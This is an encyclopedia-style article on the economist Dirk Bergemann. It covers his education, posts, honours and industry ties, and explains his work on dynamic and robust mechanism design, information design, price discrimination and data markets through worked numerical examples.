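# The career and research of Dirk Bergemann, from mechanism design to the pricing of AI

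## Education, posts and honours

Dirk Bergemann, a German-American economist born in 1964, is the Douglass and Marion Campbell Professor of Economics at Yale University, where he has taught since 1995. He studies markets in which some participants know things that others do not, such as an auction where only the bidders know what the object is worth to them. Most of his work is on the design of auctions and contracts, the effects of information on games and markets, and the trade in personal data. Since 2025 he has also written about how companies should price large language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code.

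The work on AI grew out of the same interest in private information. A company that sells access to a language model cannot see how much a given customer values it, and customers use the same model for tasks as different as translation and software development. *The Economics of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, starts from this variety of uses. Their *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* shows that, under certain assumptions, the provider's problem can be reduced to a type of pricing problem that economic theorists have studied for decades. Bergemann's page on RePEc, an index of economics research, also lists two papers from 2025 on the pricing of cloud computing. The Cowles Foundation, Yale's economics research institute, issued those two and the first language-model paper under consecutive numbers, 2423 to 2425, which suggests that he came to language models as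 one more computing service sold by the unit.

### The basic ideas of mechanism design

Mechanism design, Bergemann's main field, is the study of which rules (auctions, contracts, price lists) produce a desired outcome when people have private information and act in their own interest.

A gym sells a pass for four visits a month and an unlimited membership. Frequent visitors would pay up to $25 a month for the pass or $60 for the membership. Occasional visitors would pay up to $20 for the pass or $30 for the membership. Each customer knows what they would pay, and economists call this private knowledge the customer's type. The gym knows that both types exist but cannot tell which type a particular customer is.

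Suppose the gym charges $20 for the pass and $60 for the membership. A frequent visitor gains $5 by buying the pass ($25 minus $20) and nothing by buying the membership, so the frequent visitors buy the pass too. The gym has to cut the membership to $55 before they gain as much from it as from the pass. (Theorists usually assume that a customer who gains equally from two options takes the one the seller intended.) The two groups then choose different products and so reveal which group they belong to, which economists call screening. Instead of offering a menu, the gym could ask people how often they exercise and assign each of them a product and a price based on the answer. Frequent visitors would lie if the prices were $20 and $60, but nobody gains by lying at $20 and $55. Rules under which each participant does best by reporting their type truthfully are called incentive compatible.

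Whether the menu is the better choice also depends on the share of customers who are frequent visitors, which the gym may not know. If 50 of 100 customers are frequent visitors, the menu brings in $3,750 a month before running costs, while selling only the membership, at $60, brings in $3,000. If 90 are frequent visitors, the menu brings in $5,150 and the membership alone $5,400. The gym therefore needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the types before learning anything about a particular customer. Much of Bergemann's work with the economist Stephen Morris, his most frequent co-author, is about what a designer can still achieve without a reliable prior.

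### Education and academic posts

According to his curriculum vitae of May 2025 (Bergemann 2025), Dirk Bergemann studied economics at the Goethe University in Frankfurt and took the Vordiplom, the intermediate degree in the German system of the time, in 1989. A Fulbright scholarship and a five-year German doctoral fellowship then supported him at the University of Pennsylvania, where he received an M.A. in 1992 and a Ph.D. in 1994. George Mailath chaired his thesis committee, which also included Andrew Postlewaite and Rafael Rob. Some online biographies date the doctorate to 1993, but Bergemann and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Dirk Bergemann* both give 1994.

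His thesis, "Essays in Learning and Intertemporal Incentives", studied how people learn over time and how that changes what they are willing to do. He continued to work on this subject, and in 2020 he and Juuso Välimäki, his main collaborator on dynamic problems, published a book with almost the same title.

He was an assistant professor at Princeton in 1994–95 and moved to Yale at the same rank in 1995. Yale gave him tenure as an associate professor in 2001, made him a full professor in 2003 and appointed him to the Campbell chair in 2005. He also held visiting posts at MIT (1998–99), the University of Munich (2003–04) and Columbia (2004–05). He added a secondary professorship in computer science in 2008 and another in finance, at Yale's School of Management, in 2015. He has also worked with computer scientists, sharing a National Science Foundation grant with Joan Feigenbaum and Scott Shenker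 from 2004 to 2008. In 2024 he was general chair of the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, a leading meeting for research that combines economics and computer science.

Bergemann chaired Yale's economics department from 2013 to 2019. In 2022 he became founding director of the university's Center for Algorithms, Data, and Market Design (CADMY). A 2025 Yale advertisement for postdoctoral posts at the center, *Postdoctoral Associate multidimensional*, describes it as a cross-university center for research at the intersection of computer science, economics and mathematics.

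Bergemann has been a staff member of the Cowles Foundation since 1996. He sat on its executive committee from the academic year 2005/06 to 2007/08 and again from 2013 to 2019, when he ran the department. He co-directed the theory program from 2005/06 to 2007/08 and in 2011/12. He does not list the directorship of the foundation among his posts.

Bergemann names 45 graduate students in his curriculum vitae, five of whom were still working on their degrees in May 2025. Several became his co-authors. He writes on language models with Alessandro Bonatti, who finished his doctorate in 2009 and went to MIT, and Alex Smolin, who finished in 2016 and is now at the Toulouse School of Economics. He directed both their dissertations. He wrote one of his two cloud-computing papers with Rahul Deb, another of his doctoral students, and the other with Michael Wang, one of the five still at Yale.

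### Honours and editorships

Bergemann's first major award was an Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowship (1999–2001), for early-career researchers. The Econometric Society, an international body for economic theory and statistics, made him a fellow in 2007, and the European Economic Association did so in 2012. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2021. He was one of 252 new members that year, seven of them economists, according to Amazon Science's *Two Amazon Scholars elected to prestigious science organizations* (2021).

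Editorships are a mark of standing in economics because editors decide which papers the leading journals publish. Bergemann was co-editor of *Econometrica*, the Econometric Society's journal and one of the most selective in the discipline, from 2014 to 2018. In 2020 he became a co-editor of *American Economic Review: Insights*, the American Economic Association's journal for short papers, and he still held that post in May 2025. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, announced that Larry Samuelson, also of Yale, would replace Matthew Gentzkow as the journal's lead editor from September 2026. The notice does not mention the co-editors, so it does not show whether Bergemann stayed on.

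### Funding and work with technology companies

The National Science Foundation, the main public funder of academic economics in the United States, has funded Bergemann through a series of grants from 1997 to 2025. He shared the first with Välimäki, six from 2001 onwards with Morris, and one from 2020 to 2024 with Bonatti, all of them research partners. A grant from the US Office of Naval Research runs from 2024 to 2029. Between 2020 and 2023 he also received funding from the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Sloan Foundation. He shared the Omidyar and Sloan grants with the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton, the latter for work on "The Data Economy". Bergemann does not give the amounts of any of these grants.

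He has also worked for several of the companies whose markets he studies. He was a consulting researcher at Microsoft Research in 2010–11 and 2015–16 and visiting research faculty at Google Research in New York in 2019–20, and he held Google faculty fellowships in 2014–15 and 2022–23. From 2020 to 2022 he was a distinguished fellow of the Luohan Academy, a research institute founded by the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. In 2021 he became an Amazon Scholar, a title for academics who work for the company alongside their university posts. Amazon Science reported at the time that he had joined the company's grocery supply chain organisation. The foundation grants on the data economy overlapped with his work for Amazon and one of the Google fellowships.

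Sources disagree on whether Bergemann's Amazon post has ended. His profile on The Org, a site that collects company charts, dates it from 2021 to 2023. However, his May 2025 curriculum vitae gives a starting year and no end, and he signed a paper first posted in March 2025 as "Yale University and Amazon". His own statements are better evidence than a compiled profile, so he very probably held the post until at least the spring of 2025. Aspen Digital's undated page on him calls him a current Amazon Scholar. He gives only his Yale address on a paper of May 2026, but that does not show whether he has left Amazon.

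*The Role of the Marketplace Operator in Inducing Competition* (Ding, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, March 2025) shows why the tie is worth knowing about. It studies a platform that sells goods itself and also takes a commission from an independent seller of the same goods. The platform sets its price and stock first, and the seller responds. Suppose the seller pays $4 per unit and owes a fifth of its revenue in commission, so that it breaks even at $5, and nobody would pay more than $10. With the paper's simple demand curve, the seller would charge $7.50 if left alone. A platform price under $5 drives the seller out, and one above $7.50 has no effect on what the seller charges. At a price in between, the platform needs enough stock to hold the seller's price down, since otherwise the seller can wait for the platform to sell out and then charge more. The platform can therefore profit from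 buying goods it knows it will never sell.

Ding and colleagues conclude that consumers are never worse off when the platform enters as a seller. The result is convenient for Amazon, where six of the seven authors had posts or, in Ding's case, did the work as an intern. Anyone can check the mathematics, but the comparison deserves more attention. The paper compares the platform's entry with a single independent seller who faces no competition, and the result also depends on the assumption that the customers with the highest valuations buy first, at the lower price.

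*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, May 2026) is closer to the job he took in 2021. It refers only to "a retailer", but it cites two internal Amazon papers and counts goods by ASIN, Amazon's product code. The retailer orders stock to suit its own warehouses and does not know what each order costs the supplier. In the paper's example, the retailer wants 40 units at one warehouse and 60 at another, which costs it $220 in transport and costs the supplier $610. Ordering 10 and 90 units instead would cost the retailer $250 and the supplier $460, a joint saving of $120.

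The retailer cannot just ask the supplier for its costs, because the supplier might exaggerate them. Bergemann and colleagues use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool of the field. Each side reports what every possible plan is worth to it, the mechanism picks the plan with the highest total value, and each side pays for the loss its participation causes the other. Here the supplier pays $30, the retailer's extra cost. The supplier has no reason to lie, because its report affects which plan is chosen but not what it pays under any given plan.

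Plain VCG leaves the whole $120 gain with the supplier, so the proposed mechanism adds a fixed activity fee. With a $50 fee, the supplier pays $80 in total and saves $150, for a net gain of $70, while the retailer gains $50. The supplier would refuse to take part if the fee exceeded $120, but the retailer does not know that limit.

A menu also works here, much as it did in the gym example. The retailer offers four plans, which move 10, 20, 30 or 40 units to the second warehouse for fees of $60, $70, $80 and $90. The supplier's transport cost plus the fee comes to $620, $580, $540 and $560, against $610 under the old order, so it picks the third plan, which is also the best one for the two firms together. The paper's tally deducts only the $50 activity fee from the supplier's profit, but the third plan is the supplier's best choice either way. The numbers are invented, and the paper reports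 no trial with actual suppliers. Real orders also change from week to week as forecasts change. For that case, the paper points to the dynamic pivot mechanism, a version of VCG for decisions that unfold over time, which Bergemann and Välimäki published in 2010.

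## Theory of mechanisms and information

### Mechanisms that run over time

Bergemann's early work with Välimäki, like his thesis, was about learning. In "Learning and Strategic Pricing" (1996), they studied a buyer who can judge rival products only by trying them, and found that sellers may charge less than cost to get the buyer to try their product. "The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism" (2010) replaces the sellers with a planner. In each period, the planner allocates something among people whose private information may change over time, aiming to maximize their total value. Bergemann and Välimäki proved that people will tell the planner the truth if each makes a new VCG payment in every period, equal to the loss that their presence imposes on the others.

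Suppose two firms need the same testing machine, which can handle one job per period. The first firm's job is worth $10 and the second's $6, and a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9). The planner serves the $10 job first. Waiting one period reduces the value of the second firm's job from $6 to $5.40, so the first firm pays the 60 cents that its presence takes from the second. The second firm pays nothing, because the first would have gone first anyway. In an ordinary auction of a single object, the first firm would pay $6, because the second would get nothing instead of using the machine a period later.

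Neither firm can gain by lying. If the second firm claimed that its job was worth $12, it would go first and pay $1, the cost of delaying a $10 job by one period. That would leave it with $5, less than the $5.40 it gets by telling the truth. The first firm could avoid its 60-cent payment by claiming a value under $6, but the delay would cost it $1. The payments work because they leave each firm with what it adds to the total value. Both jobs together are worth $15.40 and the second alone is worth $6, so the first firm keeps the difference of $9.40.

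Everyone in this example knows their value from the start, so the planner could settle the whole schedule in the first period, but that is no longer possible when people learn as they go. Bergemann and Välimäki's main application is a licence that the planner leases out each period, where only the current holder learns more about what it is worth to them. Suppose the licence is worth $6 a period to firm A. Firm B knows only that it is worth either $10 or nothing to B, with equal probability, and would find out which by holding it for one period. B's expected value is only $5, but B should still go first. Giving B the first period loses $1 in expected value, but half the time it reveals that the licence is worth $4 a period more to B than to A from then on. B pays $6 for each period it holds the licence, which is what A would have made from it. B therefore expects to lose $1 in the first period,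 and accepts this because of the possible gain later.

If a third firm, C, is in the same position as B, B's payment rises to $7.70, although no rival expects to make more than $6 from the licence in the current period. Without B, the planner could try C and fall back on A if C's use proved worthless, and that plan is worth the equivalent of $7.70 a period. B's payment stays the same for as long as B keeps the licence, whatever B learns about the licence.

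The proof assumes that each participant's information is statistically independent of everyone else's, which would not hold for two oil companies exploring neighbouring fields. It also assumes that all participants discount the future at the same rate and value money in the same way, and that the planner knows the probabilities with which values change over time. Under these conditions, reporting truthfully is each participant's best choice in every period, whatever the others currently know, and nobody would rather leave. The guarantee does not cover information that arrives later, so Firm B may well come to regret taking the licence.

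Other payment schedules would give the same incentives. In the machine example, the first firm could pay 67 cents one period later instead of 60 cents now. Bergemann and Välimäki exclude such schedules by requiring that people who can no longer affect any decision neither pay nor receive anything. With this requirement, their mechanism is the only efficient one in which truth-telling and staying are always best, provided the possible preferences are varied enough. The planner never needs outside money, but the participants as a group may pay more than they receive. Susan Athey and Ilya Segal had proposed a mechanism in 2007 that balances the budget in every period. Bergemann and Välimäki present theirs as the alternative for cases where people must be free to leave at any time.

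### Rules that work for any beliefs

Unlike the firms in these examples, bidders in many real auctions have to guess how much their rivals value what is for sale. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at $10,000 and faces one rival. If she thinks the rival is equally likely to bid anything from zero to $10,000, her best bid is $5,000. If she thinks the range is $6,000 to $8,000 instead, her best bid is $8,000. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. She should then bid $10,000 in both cases, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays.

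Standard theory avoids the guessing by assuming that the designer and all the bidders share one prior, from which everyone can work out everyone else's beliefs. The economist Robert Wilson objected in 1987 that this assumes far too much common knowledge. Bergemann and Morris (2012) start from his objection in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* and point to well-known results that fail when beliefs may vary more freely. One is that first-price and second-price auctions raise the same revenue on average. Hanming Fang and Morris found in 2006 that this fails if each bidder also has a rough idea of the rival's value, and that neither format then always earns more.

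In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a seller facing bidders with correlated values can often take their entire gain. The seller adds side bets on what the other bidders will report, with odds acceptable only to a bidder who has told the truth. This works if a bidder's beliefs reveal the bidder's value. Zvika Neeman showed in 2004 that it fails if bidders with different values can hold the same beliefs.

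A rule avoids the problem if it is ex post incentive compatible, meaning that telling the truth is still best once all types are known, as long as the others have told the truth too. Such a rule works for any beliefs, since a report that is best in every case is also best on average. In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris proved that a rule that works for all beliefs must be ex post incentive compatible in two important settings. In the first, the designer wants a single specified outcome for each combination of types. In the second, the designer cares only about the allocation and may charge or pay people any amounts. The reason is easiest to see in the first setting. A rule that works for all beliefs must make truth-telling best for someone who is certain of the others' types, and since this holds whatever those types are, the rule meets the ex post condition.

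The equivalence can fail when the designer would accept any of several outcomes. Each set of beliefs may then have a suitable choice of outcome, although no single choice suits every set. The equivalence also fails in some settings where the payments have to add up to zero, as they might among business partners, because one partner's payment is then another's income and the designer cannot adjust them separately.

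The ex post condition is easy to meet when people know their own values, as in the second-price auction, but harder when one person's information affects what the item is worth to another. Suppose two companies bid for an oil field, and the field is worth to each company its own estimate plus half of its rival's. With estimates of $8 million and $6 million, it is worth $11 million to the first company and $10 million to the second. The designer sells to the company that reports the higher estimate, and charges what the field would be worth to that company if its own estimate equaled its rival's. That is $9 million ($6 million plus $3 million), so the first company gains $2 million. The second could win only by reporting more than $8 million, and would then pay $12 million for a field worth $10 million to it. But the first company has to trust its rival's report. If the rival reported $7 million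 when its true estimate was $2 million, the first company would pay $10.5 million for a field worth $9 million to it.

Each company's information in this example is a single number. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) studied private information that has several dimensions and also affects other people's values. They proved that for almost all preferences of this kind, even when payments are allowed, a rule without random choices can be ex post incentive compatible only if it always picks the same alternative. Any other rule would require everyone to trade off one piece of information against another at the same rate, and people's valuations almost never meet this condition.

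*The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) gives a simple example of the conflict in a setting without payments. Two people choose between a safe option worth zero to both and a risky one worth, to each of them, their own signal plus half of the other's. The rule picks the risky option only if both would gain. If the first person's signal is −0.3 and the second's is 0.4, the first would lose 0.1 and the second would gain 0.25, so the rule picks the safe option. If the second person's signal were 0.8, both would gain and the rule would pick the risky one. The second person therefore reports 0.8 when the true signal is 0.4. The paper shows that, without payments, every rule that responds to the reports gives someone a reason to misreport in some cases, even when each person's information is a single number. The exceptions are settings close to one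 of two extremes, where nobody's information matters to anyone else or where everybody wants the same thing.

Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, showed that the impossibility result of Jehiel and colleagues does not extend to ordinary auctions. This matters for robust mechanism design because real information often has several dimensions. A bidder may know one thing about how well a house suits their family and another about what it would fetch on resale. The impossibility result assumes that at least two people care about the difference between any two outcomes, but a losing bidder usually does not care whether a rival gets the object or nobody does. Bikhchandani constructs a mechanism for this case that offers each bidder a personal price, calculated from the other bidders' reports. The seller has to keep the object when the two highest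 values are close, so some worthwhile sales never happen.

Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007), in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, themselves found another way around the impossibility result. They require each person's choice to be best given only what the mechanism reveals about the others, and give an example in which a rule that responds to reports meets this weaker condition. The impossibility result therefore matters most for collective decisions such as votes and public projects. In those cases the outcome will often depend on people's beliefs about each other, and a designer has to make assumptions about those beliefs.

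Even a rule that passes the ex post test may have other equilibria in which people lie. In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) found that ruling out these equilibria requires a strict version of ex post incentive compatibility and a limit on how strongly each person's value depends on the others' information.

### Information design

In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) describe information design as the reverse of mechanism design. In information design, the rules of the game are fixed and the designer chooses what the players learn.

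There are endless ways of giving people information, which makes the problem look unmanageable. Bergemann and Morris deal with this by imagining a mediator who knows the true state of the world and privately recommends an action to each player. A recommendation rule is obedient if no player who hears their recommendation can do better, on average, by taking a different action. For a single player with no information of their own, this means that for each recommended action *a* and each alternative *b*,

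Σ ψ(θ) σ(a|θ) u(a,θ) ≥ Σ ψ(θ) σ(a|θ) u(b,θ),

where the sums run over the possible states θ, ψ(θ) is the prior probability of a state, σ(a|θ) is the probability that the mediator recommends *a* in that state, and u is the player's payoff. With several players, the sums also run over what the others know and do. Bergemann and Morris call any obedient rule a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

The Bayes correlated equilibria are all the outcomes that could arise under some information structure. Any signal a person receives leads them to take some action. If a mediator replaced the signal with a recommendation to take that action, the person would follow it, because it was already their best choice. Conversely, a designer can produce any obedient rule by sending its recommendations as signals. The obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can find the best or worst outcome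 quickly with standard linear programming.

Bergemann and Morris (2019) illustrate this in *Information Design* with a firm deciding whether to invest. Investing pays 0.5 in a good state and −1 in a bad one, the two states are equally likely, and not investing pays nothing. Without information, the firm expects to lose 0.25 by investing, so it never does. With full information, it invests only in the good state, so the probability of investment is 0.5.

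A government that wants as much investment as possible can do better than giving the firm full information. When the state is good, it always recommends investing, and when the state is bad, it does so half the time. A firm that hears this recommendation knows that the state is good with probability two thirds. Its expected payoff from investing is then zero, so it is willing to invest, and it does so with an overall probability of 0.75. If the government recommended investing any more often in the bad state, the firm would ignore the recommendation. The firm gains nothing from this advice on average, whereas full information would have been worth 0.25 to it.

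The government has less influence over a firm that has its own information. Suppose the firm already has a signal that is right 80% of the time, and the government knows what the signal was. The probability of investment must then lie between 0.2 and 0.65, while an uninformed firm could be kept from investing at all. Bergemann and Morris prove that in every game, the more the players know to begin with, the fewer outcomes are possible.

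The example with one uninformed firm is a relabelled version of the leading example in "Bayesian Persuasion" (2011) by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge. Their theory has one receiver and one sender, who prefers some outcomes to others. Bergemann and Morris allow for many players, who may have information of their own, and describe all the possible outcomes before asking which one anyone would prefer. Often nobody is designing the information. An economist may not know what the people in a market know, and the Bayes correlated equilibria then show which outcomes are possible. Bergemann and Morris call this the metaphorical use of information design and emphasize it more than actual persuasion. They have applied it to the limits of price discrimination and, with Tibor Heumann, to how much an economy's total output can fluctuate when firms are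 unsure about their productivity.

A designer who wants to influence several players must also decide whether to inform them publicly or privately. Suppose there are two firms like the one above, and each earns an extra 0.1 if both invest. The government should send both the same message, since a firm that hears "invest" then knows that the other has heard it too. This way, the government can get each firm to invest with probability 0.83. If each firm instead loses 0.1 when both invest, private messages work better, because the government can avoid telling both firms to invest at once in the bad state.

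The 0.83 figure assumes that the designer can choose which equilibrium the firms play, an assumption the one-firm example did not need. A firm that hears "invest" expects to lose 0.1 if the other firm stays out, so both firms staying out is also an equilibrium. In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva drop the assumption that the designer can choose, and work out the best information for an investment game in which the players settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. Actual persuasion also requires the designer to commit to a recommendation rule before learning the state. A government that could change its mind would recommend investing every time, and the firms would start to ignore the recommendation. An economist who only wants to know what is possible does not need to assume commitment, but must still assume that the players share a prior and respond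 correctly to what they learn.

### Choosing the rules and the information together

A seller may be able to choose both the menu and what buyers know about the goods. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) studies this choice for a seller with a fixed stock of goods of different quality. Each buyer wants one good, and a buyer's value is the amount they would pay per unit of quality.

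They rank the buyers from 0 (lowest value) to 1 (highest), and write W(t) for the value that the buyer at rank t expects and X(t) for the quality that this buyer receives. If the lowest buyer gets nothing or has a value of zero, the seller's average revenue per buyer is

∫ (1 − t) W(t) dX(t).

The formula adds up the revenue from each increase in quality. When quality rises at rank t, the seller can charge all buyers at or above that rank, a share 1 − t of the total, for the improvement. The price is what the improvement is worth to the buyer at rank t, because at a higher price that buyer would choose the lower quality.

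The menu and the information enter this formula in similar ways. Withholding information replaces the values of several buyers with their average, and offering a lottery over several goods replaces the goods' qualities with their average. Bergemann and colleagues can therefore solve both problems with the same mathematics. They find that a seller who controls only the information or only the menu may do best by keeping all buyers, or all goods, separate, but a seller who controls both always does best by giving the same information to at least some buyers with different values.

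An example with two buyers shows why. One values quality at $9 a unit and the other at $5, and the seller has one good with two units of quality and one with a single unit. If the buyers know their values, the seller can charge $5 for the lesser good and $14 for the better one, or $19 in total. As in the gym example, the first buyer would switch to the lesser good if the better one cost any more. If neither buyer knows which value is theirs, both expect $7 a unit and the seller can charge $7 and $14, or $21 in total. The better good may now go to the buyer who values quality less, which lowers the buyers' expected total value from $23 to $21, but the seller collects all $21.

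The same mathematics applies to an auction of one object, where a bidder's chance of winning takes the place of quality. If the object always goes to the bidder who expects to value it most, the seller earns most by letting bidders with values below some threshold learn them exactly and telling the others only that their values are above it. Bidders above the threshold then all expect the same value and bid each other up. As the number of bidders grows, the threshold rises so that about two bidders, on average, are above it.

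These results require a seller who can control what buyers know about their own values. A shop can rarely do that, but an online advertising platform may know more than the advertiser about the person who will see an ad. Bergemann and colleagues relate the problem to their work on digital advertising and data markets, where information about people is for sale.

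## Models of markets for data

Anyone who controls what an advertiser learns about a consumer can charge for that information. Bergemann has modeled this trade mainly with Alessandro Bonatti, his former doctoral student, to study what data are worth and who gains from their sale.

Bergemann and Bonatti began with advertising. In "Targeting in Advertising Markets" (2011), they compared media that show everyone the same advertisement with media that can target specific audiences. Better targeting makes an advertisement more valuable because it reaches more of the people who want the product, but it also splits the audience into small markets with few competing advertisers. For example, a site read only by anglers attracts few advertisers besides makers of fishing tackle. They found that the price of advertising therefore first rises and then falls as targeting improves.

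"Selling Cookies" (2015) models the sale of data about individual consumers. The cookies of the title are small files that let websites recognise a browser. A data provider knows how valuable each consumer is to each advertiser, and charges advertisers for each consumer they look up. Some advertisers buy data on their best prospects to spend more on them, while others buy data on their worst prospects to avoid them.

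Bergemann and Bonatti (2018) point out in *Markets for Information* that a company can also profit from data without handing them over. A data broker sells a list of names, for example, while a search engine keeps its data and sells an advertising slot next to a particular query.

### The limits of price discrimination

A seller who buys data on its customers can charge them different prices. Economists have studied particular ways of dividing a market since the 1920s. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015), Bergemann, Brooks and Morris worked out what can happen under every possible division.

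Suppose 18 people each want one unit of a product that costs nothing to make. Six value it at $1, six at $2 and six at $3, so the product can create $36 of value. A seller who must charge everyone the same price earns the most at $2. Twelve people buy, the seller earns $24 (an average of about $1.33 across all 18 people), and the people who value the product at $3 gain $6 in total. A seller who knows each person's value can charge each person that amount and earn the full $36, an average of $2 per person.

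Data can also help consumers without costing the seller anything. Suppose the seller learns only which of two groups each person belongs to:

| Group | Worth $1 | Worth $2 | Worth $3 | Price | Seller earns | Buyers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 6 | 2 | 4 | $1 | $12 | $10 |
| Smaller | 0 | 4 | 2 | $2 | $12 | $2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 | | $24 | $12 |

In the larger group, the seller would earn $12 at any of the three prices, so it is willing to charge $1. In the smaller group, $2 is the best price, since $3 would bring in only $6. The seller still earns $24 in total, but now everybody buys, and the buyers' gain doubles to $12, or two thirds of a dollar per person.

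A slightly different division can leave consumers with no gain from buying. It splits the smaller group in two, putting one of the $2 buyers with both $3 buyers and leaving the other three $2 buyers by themselves. The seller can then charge $3 in the larger group and in the new group with the $3 buyers, and $2 in the last group. The seller still earns $24, but only nine people buy, and each pays exactly what the product is worth to them.

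Bergemann and colleagues proved that every combination of gains between these extremes is also possible. The only limits are that consumers cannot lose by buying, that the seller earns at least as much profit as it would by charging everyone the same price, and that their combined gains cannot exceed the full value. The proof treats the seller's data as an information structure and finds the outcomes possible under all such structures at once.

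Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a secondary result of the original article, which held that a seller can reproduce any outcome by dividing buyers into segments and charging one fixed price in each. Suppose half the buyers value a product at $1 and half at $2, and the seller tosses a coin for each buyer to choose between those prices. The group offered $1 and the group offered $2 then contain the same mix of buyers, so under the article's definition they form a single segment, which cannot have two fixed prices. The error does not affect the main theorem.

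A seller with full data would rather take the $36 than choose the division that is best for consumers, and a company that sells data to the seller would earn most by making that possible. In an earlier version of the article, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) suggested that an internet company might choose the division that is best for consumers and give its data away to help them, perhaps under pressure from regulators. One difficulty they noted is that the company has to assign people with the same value to different prices at random. In the example, someone who values the product at $3 has a one-in-three chance of paying $2, and could be sure of paying $1 by passing for someone who values it at $1. The company would therefore need data that consumers cannot easily falsify.

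The results change if the seller can vary quality as well as price, as the gym did with its pass and membership. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2024) study this case in *Screening and Segmenting*. Suppose four buyers value quality at $1 a unit and four at $2, and a good with *q* units of quality costs *q*²/2 dollars to make. Any basic version for the $1 buyers would cost the seller more in discounts to the $2 buyers than it brought in, so the seller serves only the $2 buyers and charges them the full amount they are willing to pay. If data allow the seller to deal with two of the $2 buyers separately, it will offer the other six buyers a basic version with half a unit of quality. The two $2 buyers in that group then gain 50 cents each, because the seller has to charge them less to keep them from switching to the basic version.

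But if at least two thirds of the buyers value quality at only $1, the seller already offers a decent basic version, and no division of the market can make consumers better off as a group. More generally, Bergemann and colleagues show that under mild conditions, every division harms consumers if demand is elastic enough relative to the seller's costs. This result is much less favorable to consumers than the 2015 one, in which some division always achieved the full value.

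Competition does not necessarily protect consumers either. *Welfare of Competitive Price Discrimination with Captive Consumers* (Chen, Shi and Zhang, 2025) studies two firms that compete for some customers while others are captive. The division of customers that is best for the firms always leaves consumers worse off than uniform prices would. Xianwen Shi is another of Bergemann's former doctoral students.

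### What data are worth to a decision-maker

Firms also buy data to make better decisions. In "The Design and Price of Information" (2018), Bergemann, Bonatti and Alex Smolin, another of Bergemann's former students, value data by how much it improves a decision.

Suppose the right decision on a loan application is worth $100 more to a lender than the wrong one. A lender who is 90% sure that an applicant will repay grants the loan and is wrong one time in ten, so a test that reveals whether the applicant will repay is worth $10. The same test is worth $40 to a lender who is only 60% sure.

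The data seller does not know how sure a particular lender is, so it screens lenders by offering a menu of tests. The best menu always includes the complete test, which reveals all the data, and may include a partial test, depending on which way the lenders lean. If the unsure lender and the confident lender both lean towards granting the loan, any partial test is worth at least four times as much to the unsure lender as to the confident one. A cheaper partial test would then mostly draw the unsure lender away from the complete test, so the seller does best to offer only the complete test at a single price.

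Now suppose the confident lender is 90% sure that the applicant will default, and there are as many such lenders as unsure ones. The seller can charge $40 for the complete test and $4 for a partial one, which confirms 40% of the good applicants and reveals nothing about the rest. The confident lender would otherwise turn everyone down. It expects one applicant in ten to be good, so the partial test corrects its decision in 4% of cases and is worth $4. The unsure lender would have granted the confirmed loans anyway. It benefits only when an applicant isn't confirmed, which lowers the chance of repayment from 60% to 47%, and this information is also worth $4. It therefore has no reason to prefer the partial test, and the seller earns $44 from each pair of lenders instead of $40.

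Adding random errors would be a poor way to degrade the test. A test that is right 94% of the time, for good and bad applicants alike, is also worth $4 to the pessimist, but it is worth $34 to the unsure lender. A seller who offered this test for $4 could charge at most $10 for the complete test. Bergemann and Bonatti conclude that a seller should withhold part of the data and never add unbiased noise. With two possible states and two possible actions, each buyer then makes only one kind of mistake. The pessimist in the example still rejects some good applicants but never lends to a bad one.

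The best menu is harder to find when the data describe many things at once. *How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally* (Li, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for sellers of large proprietary datasets.

### Data externalities

The seller of the loan test already has its data, but a seller of consumer data must first get it from consumers. In "The Economics of Social Data" (2022), Bergemann, Bonatti and Tan Gan, then a doctoral student at Yale, study an intermediary that buys data from consumers and resells it to a firm. They ask why consumers would agree to sell if the firm will use the data to charge them more.

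Suppose a consumer is equally likely to be willing to pay $6 or $10 for the first unit of a product, and $1 less for each further unit. The product costs nothing to make. A firm that does not know the consumer's taste charges $4 a unit and earns $16 on average, while the consumer gains $10. A firm that does know charges $3 or $5 and earns $17 on average, while the consumer gains $8.50. The data are worth $1 to the firm and cost the consumer $1.50, so an intermediary could not profit by buying them from the consumer and selling them to the firm.

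The intermediary can make a profit when two consumers have the same taste. Once one of them sells their data, the firm knows the other's taste too. The other consumer then loses $1.50 whether or not they sell, so they will accept almost nothing for their own data. If each expects the other to sell, the intermediary can buy both consumers' data for almost nothing and charge the firm $2, although the consumers lose $3 in total. This effect of one person's data on another is called a data externality.

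Bergemann and Bonatti describe an early version of the model in which each consumer's demand has a shared part and a personal part. Consumers can ask to be paid only for what their own data add, while the intermediary can charge the firm for everything the data reveal together. The intermediary profits if there are enough consumers or if the shared part is large enough. With slightly too few consumers, it may still profit by making the data less precise, because the firm then reacts less to what each person reveals and people ask for less money.

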